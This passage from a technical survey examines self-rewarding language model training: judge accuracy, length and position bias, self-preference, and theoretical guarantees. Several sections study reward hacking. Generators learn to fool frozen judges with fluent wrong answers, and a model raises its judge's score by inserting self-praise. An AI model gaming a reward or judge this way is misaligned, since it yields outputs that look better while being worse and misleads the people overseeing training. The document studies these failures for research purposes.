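Suppose the correct order of four answers is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model scores them 9, 6, 7 and 3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one, answers 2 and 3, is in the wrong order, so the reward is $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. If the model had given answers 2 and 3 the same score, the reward would have been $5/6 \approx 0.83$. A model that is unsure about a pair therefore loses less by calling it a tie than by getting it wrong.

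The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended prompts so that the model gains some skill at judging before its verdicts are used as rewards. GRPO then uses only the differences between the eight scores. If the judge raised all its scores equally over time, as Wu and colleagues' judge tended to, the training signal would stay the same until the scores reached the top of the scale.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, training on the full mixture scored higher than training with a separate reward model on mathematics (35.66 to 32.66, averaged over six benchmarks) and on AlpacaEval (44.84 to 42.24). The version that scored higher on RewardBench (85.15 to 83.55) used no open-ended prompts. The ratios below are for labelled preferences, checkable problems and open-ended prompts, in that order.

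| Training data | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| 1:1:0, no open-ended prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 1:0:1, no checkable problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 0:1:1, no labelled preferences | Not reported | Not reported | 62.39 |
| 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | Not reported |
| 3:1:1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | Not reported |

Without labelled preferences, the model was only about five points better at judging than before training, whereas the version trained with them reached about 85. Practice at solving problems and scoring its own answers therefore did little to improve this model's judging. Lu and colleagues don't report an AlpacaEval score for the version without labels, so we can't tell whether its poor judging made its answers worse.

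They also conclude that checkable problems improve judging, because the 1:1:0 version beat the separate reward model. But the 1:0:1 version, trained without checkable problems, also beat the reward model, scoring 84.70, so most of the advantage must come from something else in the training.

The 1:0:1 model scored its own answers without ruining its judging. That is consistent with the two skills improving together, but Lu and colleagues report no measurements of judging during training, and no run with the judge frozen after the first 100 steps. Their "co-evolution" describes a design that had good final results, not something they observed.

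### What keeps the judge accurate

The four loops give the judge very different amounts of outside information.

| Loop | Judgment training before the loop | Judgment training during the loop | Change in judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Evaluations that match human rankings | None | 78.7% to 81.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same evaluation data | The model's own comparisons of judgments, for two rounds | 63.2% to 63.0% with humans, 61.7% to 64.5% with GPT-4 |
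| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Comparisons labelled by other models | None | 92.8% to 92.2% (7B), 95.6% to 95.6% (72B) |
| Lu and colleagues | None | Labelled preferences throughout | 57.2 to about 85 |

The tests differ between rows, so only the changes within a row mean much. The one large improvement came from labels, which any reward model also learns from. In the other loops, the judge mostly stayed about as good as it was at the start. The generator can improve without a constant supply of new labels, but there is little evidence here that the judge can get much better without them.

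*J-Zero* (2026) may be a modest exception. It trains a challenger, a solver and a judge together, without an initial dataset, and the judge's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was largest on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, which suggests that the judge came to rely less on presentation. The stated purpose of updating the judge is to keep it suited to the latest solver, a more realistic aim for these loops than continual improvement.

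Software can sometimes supply the labels. *SPARK* (2025) describes training a single model to solve problems with known answers, then reusing its attempts as judging exercises. Each batch contains reliably labeled new examples from the current generator, so the judge's training data can't go out of date. However, the model practices judging only on problems with checkable answers, and its verdicts matter most on problems without them.

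A stronger model can also supervise the judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic writes comments, a generator revises its answer, and an outside model, gpt-oss-120B, supplies the critic's reward. Training alternates between the critic and the generator for three rounds. This should be more stable than using a meta-judge that shares the judge's weights, but it makes the loop depend on the outside model's preferences.

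By contrast, part of the reward in *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) depends only on format. The judge gets 1 point for an output with exactly one valid score, whatever that score is. This keeps the loop running, because the software has to read the score, but it doesn't reward the judge for scoring accurately.

### How the gains run out

Some saturation is inevitable when a scale has a maximum. When the average score is 4.7 out of 5, most answers to a prompt score nearly the same, and small random differences between judgments decide which answer wins. Wu and colleagues needed 11 judgments per answer partly for this reason, and they list the five-point scale among their method's limitations. Direct comparisons, such as those between steps in mathematics, have no maximum score.

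*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* found that the answers can also become too similar to learn from. As the easy comparisons disappear, the judge has to improve just to keep its labels equally accurate. This may be why steady judging accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee steady progress.

A loop can also fail from the start, as Zhou and colleagues' plain self-judging model did when its verdicts were close to guesses. Their remedy relied on agreement between the model's written verdicts and DPO's implied preferences. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), reviewing this work in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, report that other researchers have added a penalty that keeps DPO's implied rewards consistent from one round to the next. Both remedies make the labels more stable without adding information about which answer people would prefer.

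The loops with separate rounds ran for two, three and four rounds, so their results don't show whether ten rounds would bring slow progress, a plateau or a decline.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why such loops improve instead of collapsing. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the model's log-probability of writing it, not a verdict the model gives. This reward is $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the model in round $t$.

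Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible generator from the section on DPO gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

A perfect update raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and $\beta = 1$. The probabilities become about 69% and 31% after one round, 84% and 16% after two, and 96% and 4% after three. The order of the answers never changes, and if the second answer was correct, training has almost eliminated it.

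Their main theorem covers updates that learn from only $n$ samples per round. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the most likely answer to prompt $x$ under the model in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{F + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad D_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{\,T-1}}}.$$

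The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)$, which is large when the initial model gives even its most likely answers low probability. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its most likely and second most likely answers. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the ideal updated model.

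So the guarantee is only that the model will become confident in the answers it favours, whether or not they are correct or match human preferences. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every question with complete certainty would satisfy it.

Fu and colleagues say that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start because $D_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including round zero, so the initial model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. Therefore $\kappa_0 \le 1/c$ and $D_T$ never exceeds $F$, which means the bound can fall by no more than half, however many rounds there are. Repetition may well help in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

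The bound is also far too loose for ordinary conversation. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, so $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least about 37,000. Ignoring $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the omitted factors, $n$ would have to exceed a billion samples per round for the bound to be informative. Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 pairs in either round. The theory fits short answers better, such as a number or a letter.

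A model's growing confidence can be a sign that training is failing. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answers 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and gets a reward for agreeing with its other samples. In the runs that collapsed, the model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions. A bonus for exploring other answers prevented this, but only if it was large enough. The bonus keeps alternative answers available, but the model still needs some other source of information to choose correctly between them.

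A learned judge can supply that information because its verdict can disagree with the generator's probabilities. This generator-validator gap, which the theory leaves out, allows a model to correct itself here, although the gap looks like a defect when the aim is consistency.

### Use in large released models

Moonshot AI used self-judging to train Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, according to the company's 2025 technical report. Supervised training on preference data prepared the model to act as a critic. During reinforcement learning, the model answered open-ended prompts and compared its answers in pairs against written criteria, and the results became rewards. Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from problems that software can check, much as in *SPARK*.

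The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes using the model's own votes on answers as feedback where no automatic check exists. Neither company reports a comparison with the same model trained with a separate judge, so the reports show that self-judging is practical at this scale but not how much it contributed.

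## When does self-judging mislead training?

A judge's random mistakes tend to average out in training, but a slight, consistent bias can become a strong bias in the generator.

Suppose a generator writes one long and one short answer to each of many prompts. The two are equally good and equally likely, but the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. With $z = \beta[\rho(\text{long}) - \rho(\text{short})]$, the average DPO loss is

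$$-0.6 \log \sigma(z) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-z),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 0.6$, or $z \approx 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios then differ by 4.05, so the odds of a long answer over a short one have risen by a factor of about 58. A generator that used to write the long answer half the time now writes it about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this point, but it moves in this direction. If the judge had tossed a coin instead, $z$ would have stayed at zero on average.

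Self-selection also amplifies this bias, but less. If 16 equally good answers are each as likely to be long as short, a long one wins the knockout tournament about 69% of the time.

Judge accuracy may not reveal this bias, because test pairs usually have a clear winner and the bias matters most when neither response is clearly better.

### Length

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all but one, Skywork, so the bias is avoidable. Judges can even favour shorter text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better, their OLMo-2 judges leaned towards shorter stories, and more so after post-training. A self-judging model can learn a length bias from its labels, as SELF-JUDGE may have done from its rule that the longer answer wins a tie.

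Answers more than doubled in length in Yuan and colleagues' training loop. If the judge even mildly preferred longer answers, that could explain the growth, although some of the added text may have been useful.

### Presentation order

The order in which a judge sees two answers can greatly affect its verdict. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about half of the Arena-Hard comparisons when Liu and colleagues swapped the answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in reward models too.

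In self-training, position bias mostly wastes data. Both samples come from the same generator and either can land in slot A, so a preference for slot A doesn't teach the generator to favor any particular kind of answer. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when it judges by content, but picks by slot in 30% of pairs. Its labels are then right $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 71\%$ of the time, so the generator learns more slowly.

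Averaging over both orders removes the slot's influence but does nothing about length, since the longer answer is longer in both orders.

Rewarding a judge for consistency doesn't always make it more consistent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used GRPO to train judges, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus of 1 if the majority of the judge's samples was also correct in both orders of the two responses. The bonus had essentially no effect. Within a group, either every correct sample gets the bonus or none does. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0.

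### Preferring one's own answers

A model that often picks its own answers may be biased towards them, or it may write better ones. To separate these explanations, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked for correctness. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. They judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

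When a model judges its own answer against another model's, choosing its own is *legitimate* self-preference if only that answer is correct and *harmful* if only the other answer is correct. On pairs with exactly one correct answer from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, about 96% of the times Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, the choice was legitimate. But when it was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

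These figures are compatible because the model's own response was rarely the wrong one. For example, if a judge's own response is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, it might choose that response in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 96% of its self-preference is legitimate, but it still chooses its own response in 80% of the pairs where that response is wrong.

Even harmful self-preference may have little to do with authorship, because a model that fails a problem will often struggle to judge any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much less often the judge voted for it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

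Models vary widely around the average. In the table, the excess is the judge's probability of voting for its own inferior answer minus its probability of voting for another model's inferior answer.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over control (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU (factual questions) | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
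| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH500 | 28.3% | −2.1 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The larger Qwen models seem to favour their own mistakes, though the strongest figures come from few examples. GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than those of other models.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, such reasoning helped inconsistently and some Qwen judges got worse.

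Results for newer models also depend on the measure. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own and others' work ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen3.6 model, but the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how different judges ranked the same answer and found self-preference in every judge. One GPT judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points (out of 5) lower than other judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of competitors, which can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly.

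### When the judge wrote both answers

Most of the self-training loops above compare only the model's own samples. If the judge adds a fixed bonus to the score of anything it generated, both answers get the bonus and it cancels out. The bonus affects the comparison only when a pair includes an answer from another source, such as a preferred answer from the dataset.

A model's preference for familiar text does not fully cancel out when it compares two of its own responses, because one can be more typical of the model than the other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable the text is to the model. The larger danger is that the generator and judge share a blind spot, so the model writes an error and then fails to notice it when judging.

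Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judging with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The model answered without showing its reasoning, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained with DPO on the verdicts. After two rounds, its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou based the reward on the correct answers instead, the judge's approval didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

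Other judges missed many of the same errors. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the model's wrong answers before self-training and 57% after, while Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to all accept an answer passed 55% of the wrong ones.

The setting is extreme because 80% of the answers were wrong, and the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

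Zhou's remedy makes the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it is judging. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems when it worked them out, so it was much better at them than the generator, which had to answer without reasoning. The remedy would help less where the model can't solve the problem, and it doesn't directly apply to questions such as which of two letters is more tactful.

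### Training against a frozen judge

Freezing the judge stops its standards from drifting but leaves it with fixed weaknesses that the generator can keep learning to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Gao, Schulman and Hilton's classic finding that, as training against an imperfect reward model continues, the learned reward can keep rising while quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, eventually falls. This is usually called *over-optimization*, and it also happens with best-of-$N$ selection.

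In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators with GRPO against frozen judges on GSM8K. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator after 150 steps, tested on 200 new problems.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
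| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

The first row, where the judge and generator share a model family and size, is closest to self-judging and has the worst result. The 7B judge was harder to fool, but it still accepted fluent solutions with wrong answers. In one, every step was right until the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Wang used no KL penalty, so the generator was freer to drift than in SELF-JUDGE, where DPO discourages it from drifting away from a reference model. The runs are therefore better evidence that a frozen judge can fail than of how often one would fail in ordinary use.

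### Accurate judges can be worse teachers

Raychev and colleagues tested whether the most accurate judge also trains the best generator. They used short stories, whose quality no program can check, so they needed a substitute for ground truth. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better, and froze the resulting model as the "Gold" judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

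Smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned from Gold's labels on about 21,800 pairs. Some learned by imitation to output one letter, as a JSFT judge does, and others learned through GRPO to reason before judging. Each judge provided the preferences for training a generator with on-policy DPO, and Gold compared the generators' stories to give each generator an Elo rating.

The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the one-letter judge produced the generator with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, or about two thirds of comparisons won. Generators trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by one-letter judges.

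Training a judge for longer could also make it less effective at training a generator. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better generator. In another comparison, a generator trained with a fully trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a generator trained with an untrained version of the same judge was rated 542.

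A likely reason is that the accuracy test uses stories written by people, while in training the judge compares stories from a generator that keeps changing. Raychev and colleagues don't establish this, and the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. Gold is also a one-letter Qwen3 model, so it may share quirks with the one-letter judges. A larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the one-letter side 42 times, about half. A high Gold rating didn't guarantee variety, and in one setting 94% of the stories from the best one-letter run had the same opening line.

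A larger judge helped more clearly. Replacing a 4B one-letter judge with a 14B one raised a 4B generator's rating from 1,467 to 1,630, averaged over the five best points in training. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8B version slightly beat the 14B one.

A model that judges itself can't have a judge larger than its generator. Developers can enlarge both, and an 8B generator with a 4B judge did reach 1,645, but a larger generator needs more compute every time someone uses it, while a larger separate judge needs more only during training. Sharing weights also means that the judge and generator must stop training at the same step. If the judge is most useful after 250 steps and the generator needs 450, no single checkpoint is best for both. Freezing a copy of the judge, as SELF-JUDGE does, lets the generator keep training without changing the judge. None of these runs shared weights between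 the two roles, so they don't show how much sharing them hurts, though SELF-JUDGE's judge does answer with a single letter, as the better judges in these runs did.

### Fresh labels and checkable answers

New human labels on the generator's current answers can be used to correct the judge's current mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on updated feedback slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains. URPO keeps labelled preferences in its training mix throughout, but they can correct only some of these mistakes because they don't cover the generator's new answers.

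Software can check some answers without relying on the judge's preferences. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) learns to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, and it can raise the score its judge gives by inserting praise for its own prediction. Part of its reward therefore comes from a rule-based check, which praise can't influence. This check covers only what rules can verify, and the rest of the reward still depends on the judge.

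### Rewarding the right reasons

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to correct the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. Their judge lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length that the prompt didn't ask for. It turns the material differences into criteria and compares the answers on each criterion before choosing between them.

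A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples. When it drafted the criteria, it saw the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to invent a rule to suit a favourite. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}, \qquad R_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the number of reference reasons, and $s_{ij}$ measures how well the judge's reason $i$ matches reference reason $j$, from 0 to 1. If the verdict is correct and the judge's reasons match two of three reference reasons with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is 0.5. Each reason can match only one reference, and extra reasons don't count, so vague claims and long lists don't increase the reward.

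After supervised training, 11.5% of the Qwen3-8B judge's verdicts were correct for the wrong reasons. Rewarding only the verdict raised that share to 21.6%, even though accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%. The full method lowered the share to 5.1% and reached 86.1% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, rewarding only the verdict lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 71.8%, while RightDiff raised it to 76.1%.

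Some of the drop to 5.1% is expected, because training rewards the judge for matching the same kind of reference reasons that the measure uses. The RM-Bench result is more independent evidence that the judge relies less on style.

### What judge-scored benchmarks can hide

Chen, Huang and colleagues also used RightDiff and several other judges to label preference pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. AlpacaEval gives each resulting model a raw win rate and a *length-controlled* one, which estimates the win rate at equal length using a statistical model of how length affects the verdict. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.5% raw and 36.2% length-controlled.

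| Judge that labelled the pairs | Raw gain (points) | Length-controlled gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Skywork | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| RubricRM | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| RightDiff-4B | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| RightDiff-8B | 13.6 | 6.3 |

The correction removes more than half of every gain. RightDiff-8B has the largest remaining gain, but it leads Skywork by only one point, which is within sampling error on 805 questions. Both keep just under half of their raw gains, so the results give little support to the claim that RightDiff teaches generators to resist the length shortcut. The experiment also leaves out a generator trained with the version of RightDiff rewarded only for verdicts, which would show whether better reasons in the judge lead to better answers.

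Length control corrects only for length. In SELF-JUDGE's UltraFeedback experiments, GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also scored AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so a generator could score higher by learning any of GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them. Using different models from the same family for labelling and scoring may not solve this, since *Who Judges Matters* cites findings that judges favour outputs from related models.

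A general benchmark can also miss a bias that a generator has learned from its judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased judges, for example toward answers that praise themselves, and used them to train generators. The generators learned some of these biases but not others, such as one for tone on an instruction-following dataset. Generators that learned a bias did worse on tests close to their training task, but for some of them, scores on the general benchmark Arena-Hard barely fell.

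Human ratings would avoid using models to grade other models, though people can also prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Raters would need to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, preferably in pairs of similar length, and someone would have to check the facts separately. About 800 comparisons would give a win rate with a standard error below two percentage points, enough to test a lead as large as the one SELF-JUDGE had over DPO on the Anthropic data.
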